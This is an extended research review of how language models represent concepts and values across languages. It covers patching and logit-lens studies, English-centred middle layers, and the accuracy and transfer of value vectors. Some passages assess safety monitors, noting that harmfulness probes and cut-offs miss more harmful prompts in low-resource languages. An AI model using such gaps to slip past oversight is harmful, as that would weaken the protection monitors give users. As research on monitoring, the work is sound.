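If concepts and languages are separate inside a model, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested this with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and checks how the output changes. Researchers don't have to decode the hidden state, because the model's remaining layers process it as usual.

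Llama 2 7B translated "book" from German into Italian in one run and "lemon" from French into Chinese in another. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still wrote the Chinese word for lemon. When they copied it at layers 12 to 16, the model wrote the Italian word for lemon, and at later layers, the Italian word for book. So the hidden state at that position represents the output language at an earlier layer than the concept.

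The model could still have separate representations of "German book" and "Spanish book", with separate machinery for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the average in place of the French word in a French-to-Chinese translation. If each language had its own incompatible representation, the average should represent the concept poorly. Instead, the correct Chinese word became more likely than when they used a hidden state from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement. Averaging across languages also helped in the other models they tested, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23.

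This is strong evidence against separate representations for each language, but much weaker evidence against a shared representation that lies close to English. If the hidden states from all five languages were near the English one, their average would be near it too, and the experiment would still have worked. Dumas and colleagues and Schut and colleagues could therefore both be right about what they measured. The concepts tested were also simple and easy to picture. Dumas and colleagues point out that they did not test words without a ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Concepts like loyalty or fairness may be more like "Waldeinsamkeit" than like "book" in this respect.

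Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses features shared across languages. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active. These triggered a concept of largeness, which later features turned into a word in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. To get this result, they had to set the replacement features to several times their natural strength.

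English still had a special role in Claude. The shared features for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, which relied more on language-specific features. English thus seems to be the default for turning a shared concept into a word. Anthropic also found that the amount of processing shared across languages increases with model size, so results from small models may understate it.

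Models don't seem to need one particular mix of training languages to share features across languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on several mixes and found that they used very similar features for different languages, with language-specific components for producing the output.

### Models with a different main language

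If the bias towards English comes from the training data, models trained on other languages should have a different bias. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama 2 had almost no Japanese in its training data. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90 per cent Japanese. LLM-jp, trained from scratch, had equal shares of Japanese and English in its training data.

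On Japanese tasks, the logit lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers and a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow's. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent when the model repeated Japanese words or filled in a missing one. Further tests used French and Chinese, which were not main training languages for any of the models. LLM-jp's middle layers leaned towards Japanese when the output was Chinese and towards English when it was French. So a model can have more than one central language, and which one appears may depend on the output language.

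The same study gives a rare example involving culture. The researchers asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The correct answer is April, which Llama 2 gave, but its middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. The wrong answer appeared at only one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp. This could mean that an English-centred representation brings American assumptions with it, which would matter for values. But the school year starts in September in many countries, and a single question is weak evidence.

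In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) examined Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages. When it translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in its later middle layers, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. On the same task, Llama 3.1 showed mostly English, and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese showed mostly Chinese. English was still the strongest language in Aya's middle layers, which is less surprising here because the source words were English. Across 54 translation tasks, the output language affected the middle layers more than the input language did, which agrees with what Zhong and colleagues saw in LLM-jp.

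More recent models show a similar influence of training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens to compare the reasoning model Qwen-3 with two models adapted to Japanese, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, at the first token of their written reasoning. English tokens became dominant at an earlier layer in Qwen-3 than in the other two. The Japanese models resembled each other until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to tokens from other languages. The study treats this evidence as only suggestive because the logit lens does not involve intervening on the model.

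Training data affects which words the lens reveals. This may not apply to value concepts, since the value vectors that Xu and colleagues extracted from Llama 2 did not cluster around the English ones.

### Does the logit lens exaggerate English?

The main objection to this evidence is that the logit lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary. Even if a hidden state represents a concept in no particular language, the lens will still return a token, and it will often be an English word because the vocabulary contains so many of them. The appearance of "flower" in the middle layers might therefore reflect the vocabulary more than how the model represents the concept.

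When Wendler and colleagues had a model repeat a word in French, German or Russian, the English word appeared before the correct one. In Chinese, the probability of the correct word rose as early as that of the English word. All the Chinese words they tested were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. This suggests that the detour through English is weaker when the model has a single token for the word in the other language.

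Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested the objection by applying three methods to the same hidden states. The first was the logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, adjusts each middle layer's hidden state to predict the last layer's as closely as possible, then decodes the result into words. The third models the hidden states of texts in each language as a normal distribution and calculates which language a new hidden state most probably belongs to, without using the vocabulary.

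The methods gave systematically different results on exam questions in languages other than English, with the ordinary lens assigning much more probability to English than the other two did. The gap between the lens and the cloud method was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, where the lens still assigned a lot of probability to English while the cloud method already assigned more to the language of the question. In Apertus, the most multilingual model, both methods assigned little probability to English in the late layers. The lens and the cloud method also gave different results throughout training in the two models whose developers had released intermediate versions.

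Bayazit and colleagues stress that no ground truth exists for a model's internal language, so their comparison can't settle which method is right, and the method that finds the least English isn't necessarily correct. Researchers train the tuned lens to predict the final answer, so it can hide a real intermediate step in English. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The cloud method learns from texts grouped by input language, so it could count a hidden state as French because the state keeps many traces of French, such as its grammar, even if the part that represents the meaning were close to English.

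The ordinary lens probably makes the role of English look larger than it is, but some of the English bias remains with the cloud method. Llama 2 and Aya-23-8B still had layers where many hidden states looked more like English than like the language of the prompt. In Apertus, when a hidden state looked more like a language other than the prompt's, that language was almost never English.

Steering and patching avoid the problem with the vocabulary because they test a hidden state by its effect on the output. The patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues support the view that languages share concepts inside the model, which the lens alone could not establish. Steering works better with vectors derived from English, which supports a bias towards English, though English may simply give cleaner vectors. Neither result supports the claim that a model literally translates everything into English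 words and back.

### When a model settles on a language

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to investigate the order in which language and content enter a hidden state. They looked for passages that a model translates well for one language pair, such as Hindi into English, and badly for another, such as Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time.

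A copied hidden state could help because it contains the meaning of the passage or because it signals the output language. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also copied hidden states from unrelated passages and the average hidden state over all passages. Both can signal the language without supplying the right content.

In Gemma 3 4B, copying a hidden state at layer 16 switched the output to English, but taking it from the right passage rather than a random one made no measurable difference to the translation. From layer 17, the right passage gave better translations. The effect was much clearer in a multiple-choice reading test. Copying the hidden state for the same question in a language the model handled well gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. With hidden states from other questions, accuracy never rose far above the 25 per cent expected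 from guessing. The choice between two languages other than English usually came at much later layers, and copying between close relatives such as Norwegian and Swedish rarely changed the output.

| Model | Number of layers | English output can be switched on | Content transfers | Choice between related languages begins to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
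| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as an English default, but the hidden states that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. The patching therefore shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for most other languages. It doesn't show that a model asked for Chinese prepares to write English first. For that, they rely on a separate check with the logit lens, which is open to the earlier objection about vocabulary.

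That check also suggests that the default is broader, including other well-resourced languages in Latin script. The earlier experiment by Dumas and colleagues fits this broader version, because the switch to Italian took effect before the concept arrived. Both versions are compatible with either reading of the middle layers. The content might arrive in an English form, or as a language-neutral concept in a hidden state that would produce English unless later layers changed it.

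Studies that break hidden states into features could easily miss the early signal. In Gemma, adding the average difference between successful and failing runs switched most outputs to English, so the signal behaves like a single direction. But adding and removing individual language features left English output between 0 and 5 per cent.

### Agents that plan in English

Some models also use English in the text they write before answering. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave eight models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and asked them to write out their reasoning and choose tools such as search, calculation and translation. The experiment recorded these choices without running the tools. On the five benchmarks adapted from public datasets, the models chose translation most often, and about 99 per cent of the reasoning text was in plain Latin characters,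 even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil.

Changing the language of a task also changed the steps the models took. The researchers compared the agreement between a model's action sequences in different languages with the agreement between two runs in the same language. With random sampling turned off, cross-language agreement was 71 to 73 per cent of same-language agreement for four of the larger models. This overstates how similar the sequences were, because even those for unrelated tasks agreed more than half the time by chance.

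To test whether translation caused the remaining agreement, Mukherjee and colleagues removed the translation tool. The similarity scores for action sequences across languages rose because the sequences became shorter, and shorter sequences score higher. After they corrected for length, agreement fell on four of six benchmarks for the three models that translated most, and on one of six for Sarvam-M, which translated least. They call the reliance on English causal, but the evidence is weaker than that because the overall direction of the effect depended on how they corrected for length in two of the three affected models.

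In a simpler test with a clearer outcome, the researchers told two models to write their reasoning in the language of the task. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma-3-27B used a non-Latin script in its reasoning 0.79 per cent of the time. Sarvam-M, which its developer specialised for Indian languages, did so 0.08 per cent of the time. The required format may have contributed to this, because its labels, such as "Thought" and "Action", were in English. The test measured only what the models wrote, and training on English examples of reasoning could produce this result whether or not their hidden states represent concepts in a form close to English.

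## Can value concepts be read from a model's activations in other languages?

Experiments with words like "flower" and "book" suggest that models represent simple concepts in a shared way across languages, but they don't show whether a model represents a value such as fairness in Tamil. Xu and colleagues tested value concepts directly. For each concept in each language, they computed a concept vector from pairs of texts, then checked how often it correctly ranked unseen pairs in the same language. Accuracy was well above chance in nearly all the languages the models had been trained on, but often poor in the others. Some concepts were also much easier to read than others.

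### Seven concepts in sixteen languages

All the pairs come from existing English datasets. Besides ETHICS, StereoSet and TruthfulQA, the researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from web pages with toxicity scores, and AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. They matched each harmful instruction with a harmless one. In every pair the positive text is the acceptable one, so the vector for "harmfulness" points from harmful to harmless.

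| Concept | Dataset | Test pairs | Acceptable text (paraphrased) | Unacceptable text (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | ETHICS | 758 | I exposed an employee who spread fake news | I covered up for an employee who spread fake news |
| Deontology | ETHICS | 398 | As a bus driver, I should drive safely | As a bus driver, I should leave passengers behind if I'm late |
| Utilitarianism | ETHICS | 4,564 | My brother and I got free milkshakes | I went out with my brother and bought a giant cream cheese shake |
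| Fairness | StereoSet | 846 | A mother is at home, working in the yard | A mother is at home, cooking in the kitchen |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 945 | Which cities get more rain than Seattle? Pittsburgh does | Which cities get more rain than Seattle? It's always raining in Seattle |
| Toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts | 2,000 | A neutral sentence opening | An obscene insult |
| Harmfulness | AdvBench | 103 | How do I tell if a customer segment is well defined? | Write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities |

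For each concept, the researchers used about four times as many pairs to compute the vector as to test it. They translated every text into fifteen other languages with Google Translate, so the test is the same in every language except for any changes introduced by translation.

Xu and colleagues ran the test on nine models: Llama 2 chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen chat (1.8, 7 and 14 billion) and BLOOMZ (0.56, 1.7 and 7.1 billion). Each of the fifteen non-English languages makes up at most 0.16 per cent of Llama 2's training data, while BLOOMZ's includes 16 per cent Chinese and 13 per cent French. Qwen's developers name only English and Chinese as training languages and don't give their shares. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so they were already ageing when the study was published in November 2024, and today's models are far more capable.

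### Scoring a pair

Written as a formula, recognition accuracy is:

Acc = (1/N) × Σ 1[v·r⁺ > v·r⁻]

N is the number of test pairs, and v·r is the score on the concept vector v of a text with hidden state r. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that hidden states had three numbers and the vector for deontology was (2, 1, −1). If the hidden state for the safe bus driver is (3, 1, 2), the score is 6 + 1 − 2 = 5. If the hidden state for the driver who leaves passengers behind is (2, 0, 1), the score is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The safe driver scores higher, so the pair counts as a success. If a second pair scores 2 and 1, it is also a success, and recognition accuracy is 100 per cent.

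But the acceptable text in the second pair scores lower than the unacceptable text in the first, so no single cut-off sorts all four texts correctly. Comparing every acceptable text with every unacceptable one gives three correct comparisons out of four, or 0.75. Balani and Panda, and Aziz and colleagues, report this second kind of score, called AUC. When the texts in each pair share a topic, a high AUC is harder to reach than a high score within pairs, because the effect of topic doesn't cancel out between texts from different pairs. The two kinds of score are therefore not directly comparable.

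### Results by language, concept and size

The table gives recognition accuracy on deontology for the Llama 2 and BLOOMZ models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Language | Share of Llama 2 data (%) | Llama 2 7B accuracy (%) | Share of BLOOMZ data (%) | BLOOMZ 7.1B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70 | 97.5 | 30.04 | 91.5 |
| French | 0.16 | 90.2 | 12.90 | 88.9 |
| Chinese | 0.13 | 91.0 | 16.17 | 88.7 |
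| Spanish | 0.13 | 91.7 | 10.85 | 92.0 |
| Portuguese | 0.09 | 92.0 | 4.91 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08 | 84.9 | 2.71 | 88.2 |
| Catalan | 0.04 | 90.2 | 1.10 | 89.4 |
| Indonesian | 0.03 | 86.4 | 1.24 | 89.2 |
| Japanese | 0.10 | 87.4 | not listed | 74.4 |
| Korean | 0.06 | 82.7 | not listed | 69.8 |
| Finnish | 0.03 | 83.4 | not listed | 64.1 |
| Hungarian | 0.03 | 81.4 | not listed | 62.3 |
| Tamil | not listed | 64.8 | 0.49 | 84.4 |
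| Telugu | not listed | 59.0 | 0.19 | 83.7 |
| Swahili | not listed | 69.1 | 0.01 | 81.4 |
| Chichewa | not listed | 65.1 | 0.00007 | 73.4 |

Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the margin above 50 is more informative than the raw score. In Llama 2, the margin is about two-thirds of the English margin for Hungarian and about a fifth of it for Telugu.

Even a small share of the training data seems to raise a language's score considerably. Llama 2 was trained on roughly 3,000 times as much English as Hungarian, but its score is only 16 points higher in English. The drop from Hungarian to the four languages missing from Llama 2's list is larger.

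The best evidence that training data matters is that the two models do badly in different languages. Llama 2 is 25 points behind BLOOMZ in Telugu and 19 points ahead in Hungarian. Both models received the same translations, so bad translation can't explain why Llama 2 does worse in Telugu and BLOOMZ does worse in Hungarian.

Scores varied as much between concepts as between languages. Averaged over all sixteen languages, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 98.7 per cent on harmfulness and 90.2 on toxicity, but only 67.5 on utilitarianism and 66.3 on fairness. It scored around 80 on the other three concepts. Qwen and BLOOMZ models of similar size also scored lowest on fairness and utilitarianism. On utilitarianism, Llama 2 scored 77.3 per cent in English but 52.5 in Tamil, barely better than chance. Its truthfulness scores varied much less, at 84.5 in English, 86.4 in French and 81.2 in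 Hungarian.

Larger models usually did better, but mainly in languages with some training data. From the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the score for deontology rose from 81.4 to 89.7 per cent in Hungarian but only from 59.0 to 61.8 in Telugu. Qwen is an exception, as its score in Telugu rose from 65.6 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 78.9 at 14 billion. The share of each language in Qwen's training data is unpublished, so we can't tell whether the larger model was trained on more Telugu.

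The middle layers gave the best results, as in the English studies. How the vector was computed made little difference. In the smallest Llama 2, mean accuracy on deontology across twelve languages was 88.2 per cent with averaged differences and 87.6 per cent with principal component analysis. Reblitz-Richardson found principal component analysis much worse, but had only 32 training pairs per concept, compared with 1,592 in this study.

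Averaging needs far fewer pairs than that. Xu and colleagues found that a small number of pairs was enough to reach the best accuracy for every concept, though they tested this only in English. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tested toxicity detection in 13 languages, using features from a sparse autoencoder. Choosing the features with only a tenth of the labelled texts preserved about 99 per cent of average performance.

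### How much weight the scores can carry

Xu and colleagues chose to count a concept as present in a model when recognition accuracy exceeds 65 per cent. The smallest BLOOMZ model passes in every language it was trained on, but only if its scores are averaged over all seven concepts. In Chichewa, it scored 55.4 per cent on utilitarianism and 59.2 per cent on fairness. Without harmfulness, its Chichewa average would fall below the threshold, to about 63 per cent.

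Reporting the best layer also inflates the scores, especially for small test sets. If the predictions from all 32 layers of the smallest Llama 2 were independent random guesses, the best layer would typically score about 55 per cent on the 398 deontology pairs and 60 per cent on the 103 harmfulness pairs. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is probably smaller. It hardly matters for a score of 90, but it makes Telugu's 59.0 much less convincing. Choosing the layer on separate data would have avoided the problem.

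A low score in Telugu may also mean that Llama 2 processes the language poorly in general, not just text about values. Xu and colleagues did not test an ordinary concept, such as past versus present tense, in the same languages, so we don't know whether scores drop more for value concepts than for others.

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) makes a related comparison for factual truth. The researchers translated English questions into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, then measured how often models answered correctly and how well detectors flagged the false answers. Models gave far fewer correct answers in the lower-resource languages, but the detectors' performance often fell much less. Detectors that used a model's internal states worked better than those that compared several sampled answers. A signal related to truth can therefore remain detectable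 in languages where a model performs poorly, though it may reflect uncertainty rather than recognition that a given statement is false.

The near-perfect harmfulness scores are the most suspect, because the two texts in a harmfulness pair usually differ in topic as well as harmfulness, so a vector could rank them correctly without detecting harm. The largest Llama 2 scored 100 per cent in all twelve languages listed in its training data, and at least 96.1 per cent in the other four. Even the smallest scored 94.2 per cent in Chichewa, where it scored only 53.6 per cent on utilitarianism.

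Balani and Panda measured how well such shortcuts work. On their easy English test set, which also uses AdvBench, a rule based only on prompt length had an AUC of 0.688. On the set with harmless requests that sound harmful, its AUC was 0.534, close to guessing.

The best layer was also later for the hard set than for the easy one. It moved from layer 13 to layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from layer 3 to layer 20 of 32 in Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. Little processing has happened by layer 3, so the easy set probably requires little more than spotting certain words. Advice to read values from the middle layers may depend on how difficult the test pairs are.

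A monitor also needs a cut-off that works in each language. Aziz and colleagues found an AUC above 0.85 for harmfulness in most of their 23 languages, but harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so a cut-off set on high-resource languages missed many of them. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language were often enough to improve the cut-off.

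How well the classifiers worked on other safety datasets depended on the model. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, the best classifier for Gemma-2-9B reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The accuracy of one for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 65.3 to 76.5 per cent after calibration with a single example.

### Do newer models narrow the gap?

Newer multilingual models seem to make some value-related distinctions about equally well in several high-resource languages. The later studies use different texts and scores from the earlier ones, so it is unclear how much these models improve on those from 2022 and 2023.

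*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the fairness test. It uses short stories in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. The question is who was uncomfortable with the phone. The researchers added either the correct answer (the grandson) or the stereotyped one (the grandfather), then trained a classifier on the hidden states to distinguish the two versions.

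The scores here are macro-F1, which averages performance on the two kinds of text and is about 0.5 for guessing. At the best layer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.845, Qwen3-8B 0.894 and Gemma-2-9B 0.899. These scores varied more between types of stereotype than between languages, with social class the easiest and sexual orientation the hardest. OLMo-7B, trained mainly on English, scored 0.757 in English but averaged only 0.556 in the other three languages. This suggests that training on more languages closes the gap between English and other languages, regardless of the model's age.

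However, the classifier may be detecting answers that contradict the story rather than stereotypes. The stereotyped answer is always wrong in these stories, so a classifier that detected only contradictions would do just as well. Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that classifiers trained on random labels performed at chance, but that result is consistent with both explanations. All four languages also have plenty of training text, so the findings may not hold for languages with less, such as Telugu.

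For toxicity, *Qwen-Scope* includes languages more distant from English and uses a stricter test than ranking pairs. It labels a text toxic if any of a few selected features becomes active anywhere in it. In English, this rule had an F1 score above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.67 for labelling every text toxic. Features chosen on English text also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly in Amharic. The larger model did better overall. Features chosen on Amharic text might work better, so these results don't rule out a readable signal in Amharic.

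Balani and Panda found a similar gap for harmfulness with their English probe. On the hard test set, Aya Expanse 8B had an AUC of 0.995 in French, 0.804 in Telugu, 0.767 in Swahili and 0.547 in Amharic. Splitting words into many tokens may explain part of the drop, but it doesn't explain the difference between Hindi and Amharic. Qwen2.5 splits the two languages about equally finely, yet from the easy to the hard set, AUC fell by 0.07 in Hindi and 0.42 in Amharic. The study covers only nine languages, too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training data.

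Most of these tests start from English texts, but *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from Chinese ones. Its twelve values, which include patriotism, dedication and the rule of law, match the Chinese government's list of "core socialist values". A language model used reports in the *People's Daily* to write dilemmas, each with one option that upholds a value and one that goes against it. Student reviewers removed weak examples, and the researchers had the rest translated into five languages and checked by people.

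In plots of Qwen3-8B's hidden states, the two kinds of option formed separate clusters, more clearly at some layers than at others. So the separation also appears in datasets that aren't written in English. But the opposing options all favour short-term or personal gain, so the clusters could reflect a general difference between selfish and unselfish choices, even if the model did not distinguish the twelve values from one another.

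## Is a value concept the same direction in every language?

Xu and colleagues computed a separate vector for each language, so good scores for deontology in Spanish and Korean could come from one shared direction or from two unrelated ones. Researchers test this by measuring the angle between the vectors, or by using one language's vector to rank texts in another. In most models, the vectors of well-resourced languages point in very similar directions. The vectors of languages with little training data tend to be less similar, though some of the lowest figures probably reflect noisy vectors rather than different concepts.

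### Angles and transfer

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is found by multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Suppose the English vector for loyalty is (2, 0) and the French one is (1.6, 1.2). The products add up to 3.2 and both vectors have length 2, so the similarity is 3.2 / (2 × 2) = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

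Cross-lingual transfer is how well a vector from one language works on text in another. For an unseen French pair, we can subtract the disloyal text's hidden state from the loyal text's and score the difference with each vector. If the difference is (−0.5, 2), the French vector's score is −0.8 + 2.4 = 1.6, which is positive and so correctly ranks the loyal text higher. The English vector's score is −1, which ranks the disloyal text higher. If the difference were (3, 0.5), both vectors would rank the loyal text higher. How well a vector transfers therefore depends on how the French texts differ from each other, not just on the similarity of 0.8.

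Xu and colleagues compare the borrowed vector with the local one:

transfer from A to B = accuracy of A's vector on B − accuracy of B's own vector on B

They count a transfer as successful if the result, averaged over the seven concepts, is zero or more. The better the local vector, the harder this standard is to meet. An English vector that ranks 88 per cent of Hungarian pairs correctly fails if the Hungarian vector ranks 89 per cent correctly, while one that ranks only 61 per cent of Telugu pairs correctly succeeds if the Telugu vector ranks 60 per cent correctly.

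### What counts as a high similarity

Vectors for different value concepts are much more similar to each other than random directions, whose similarity would be near 0. Xu and colleagues measured the average similarity between English and French vectors, both for the same concept and for different concepts, such as truthfulness in English and toxicity in French.

| Model | Same concept, English and French | Different concepts, English and French | Different concepts, both English |
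|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

They take the gap between the first two columns as evidence that cosine similarity is meaningful here, which seems right. But a baseline of 0.54 means that the seven vectors have a lot in common. Since the positive text is always the acceptable one, they may share a general contrast between acceptable and unacceptable, or something more superficial, such as tone. A similarity of 0.5 between two languages' fairness vectors could therefore come entirely from what all seven vectors share, and not from anything specific to fairness.

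The problem is worse for raw hidden states, which tend to lie in a narrow cone, so any two of them look similar (*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, 2026). In several Qwen models, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average similarities above 0.90 between the hidden states of unrelated questions. Concept vectors mostly avoid this problem, because subtracting the hidden states of one text in a pair from those of the other removes what the two have in common.

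*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* corrects for its baseline μ by subtracting it from the similarity and dividing by 1 − μ. For the English and French vectors, the same correction gives (0.95 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.89 in Llama 2, 0.86 in Qwen and 0.89 in BLOOMZ. The adjustment is rough because the correction was meant for hidden states, but it suggests that the English and French vectors match on the particular concepts and not just on what is acceptable.

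Xu and colleagues give these baselines only for English and French, two related languages with plenty of text online. A low similarity between English and Chichewa is harder to interpret without knowing how similar the vectors for different concepts are in that pair. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with vectors for the tools a model can call. Vectors for the same tool were similar across languages, but so were vectors for different tools.

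The measured similarity also depends on how researchers compute the vectors. For the six English moral foundations that Reblitz-Richardson studied, the average similarity was 0.41 with differences in means and 0.22 with classifier weights. A similarity of 0.3 in a study that uses classifiers might therefore correspond to about 0.6 in one that uses differences in means.

### Which languages have similar vectors

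The value vectors for English are outliers in Llama 2 7B, while those for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa are outliers in BLOOMZ 7.1B. In BLOOMZ, the eight languages with more training data mostly have similar vectors, though Spanish is an exception that Xu and colleagues can't explain. In Qwen 7B, neither the English nor the Chinese vectors closely match those of the other languages.

They conclude that vectors are most likely to differ between high-resource and low-resource languages. This fits all three models, but the outlier in Llama 2 is English, the language with the most data, while the outliers in BLOOMZ are the languages with the least. A shortage of data could make the Chichewa vector noisy, but it can't explain why the English vector differs from the others in Llama 2.

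Translation might explain why English vectors stand apart from those of other languages in some models, because the machine-translated texts could share a style that makes their vectors more alike. Xu and colleagues consider only the opposite risk, that translation makes the other languages look more like English. But BLOOMZ received the same translations and its English vectors did not stand apart, so translation can't be the whole explanation.

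In both models, related languages also tended to have similar vectors. Tamil and Telugu, both Dravidian languages, had very similar vectors in BLOOMZ, although these were unlike the vectors of most other languages. The same was true of Swahili and Chichewa, both Niger-Congo languages. In Llama 2, the English vectors were closest to those of French, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan.

To test this more generally, Xu and colleagues correlated the similarity of the concept vectors between languages with how similar the languages are in ancestry, syntax, location and sound. Across all pairs of languages, they found almost no relationship. They then split the pairs into those with at least one high-resource language and those with two low-resource languages, calculated the correlation in each group and averaged the two.

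| Similarity in | Llama 2 7B, all pairs | Llama 2 7B, split | Qwen 7B, all pairs | Qwen 7B, split | BLOOMZ 7.1B, all pairs | BLOOMZ 7.1B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | −0.04 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Syntax | −0.12 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Location | −0.25 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Sound | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

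Differences in the amount of training data can hide similarities between related languages when all language pairs are analyzed together. English and French are related, but Llama 2 was trained on more than 500 times as much English, and English vectors differ from those of other languages. Languages with little training data have vectors that resemble one another, even when the languages are unrelated, as Finnish and Vietnamese are. Comparing only languages with similar amounts of training data removes much of this effect.

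The split correlations are based on very few pairs, though. English is the only high-resource language in Llama 2, so one of its two groups has just 11 pairs, yet it is given the same weight as the other group, which has 55. In BLOOMZ, the smaller group has six pairs. The unexpected correlation of −0.26 for sound in BLOOMZ gives some idea of how much chance could affect these numbers. The link with syntax is the most convincing because it appears in all nine models, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.67.

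### Transfer from dominant languages

In Llama 2 and Qwen, vectors mostly transferred from languages with more training data to languages with less. For each of eight languages, Xu and colleagues counted how many of the other seven languages' vectors worked without a loss of accuracy. None worked for English in any of the three Llama 2 models, while six worked for Indonesian in the 7-billion-parameter model.

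Transfer was more balanced in BLOOMZ, although transfer to its scarcest languages was still mostly one-way. In the 7.1-billion-parameter model, vectors from all seven other languages ranked English texts at least as well as the English vector did. Larger models generally transferred better. From the smallest to the largest model, the average success rate over the eight languages rose from 48 to 71 per cent in BLOOMZ and from 30 to 47 per cent in Llama 2. Similarity between the vectors did not increase steadily with size, which again suggests that similarity and transfer measure different things.

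The scoring method could produce the one-way pattern by itself, because English vectors set a high bar and those of low-resource languages a low one. To check whether transfer merely follows accuracy, Xu and colleagues compared cases where the source language had the higher recognition accuracy with cases where it had the lower. Twelve languages give 132 combinations of source and target, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

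| Model | Successful transfers from the more accurate language | Successful transfers from the less accurate language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36 of 66 | 4 of 66 |
| Qwen 7B | 40 of 66 | 10 of 66 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 45 of 66 | 22 of 66 |

They correctly conclude that accuracy does not fully determine transfer, because nearly half of the transfers from a more accurate language failed in Llama 2 and a third of those from a less accurate one succeeded in BLOOMZ. But accuracy still matters a lot. In Llama 2, transfers from the more accurate language were nine times as likely to succeed as transfers from the less accurate one. Reporting how many pairs each borrowed vector ranked correctly, without subtracting the local score, would have made it easier to tell whether a transfer failed because the borrowed vector was bad or because the local score was high.

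In Llama 2, the English vectors are the least similar to those of other languages, yet they transfer well. One reason is that the difference is small in absolute terms. The English and French vectors, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.95, or an angle of about 18 degrees, although French is among the closest languages to English in this model.

The other reason is that the part of a vector specific to one language may not affect its scores in another. Suppose hidden states have three numbers. The first tracks the concept in every language, the second varies only between English texts, and the third is an irrelevant feature of French texts. The English vector is (2, 2, 0) and the French vector, which includes some of the irrelevant feature, is (2, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is only 0.63. If a French pair differs by (1, 0, −3), the French vector scores it 2 − 3 = −1, which has the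 wrong sign. The English vector scores it 2, which has the right sign, because its second number is multiplied by zero.

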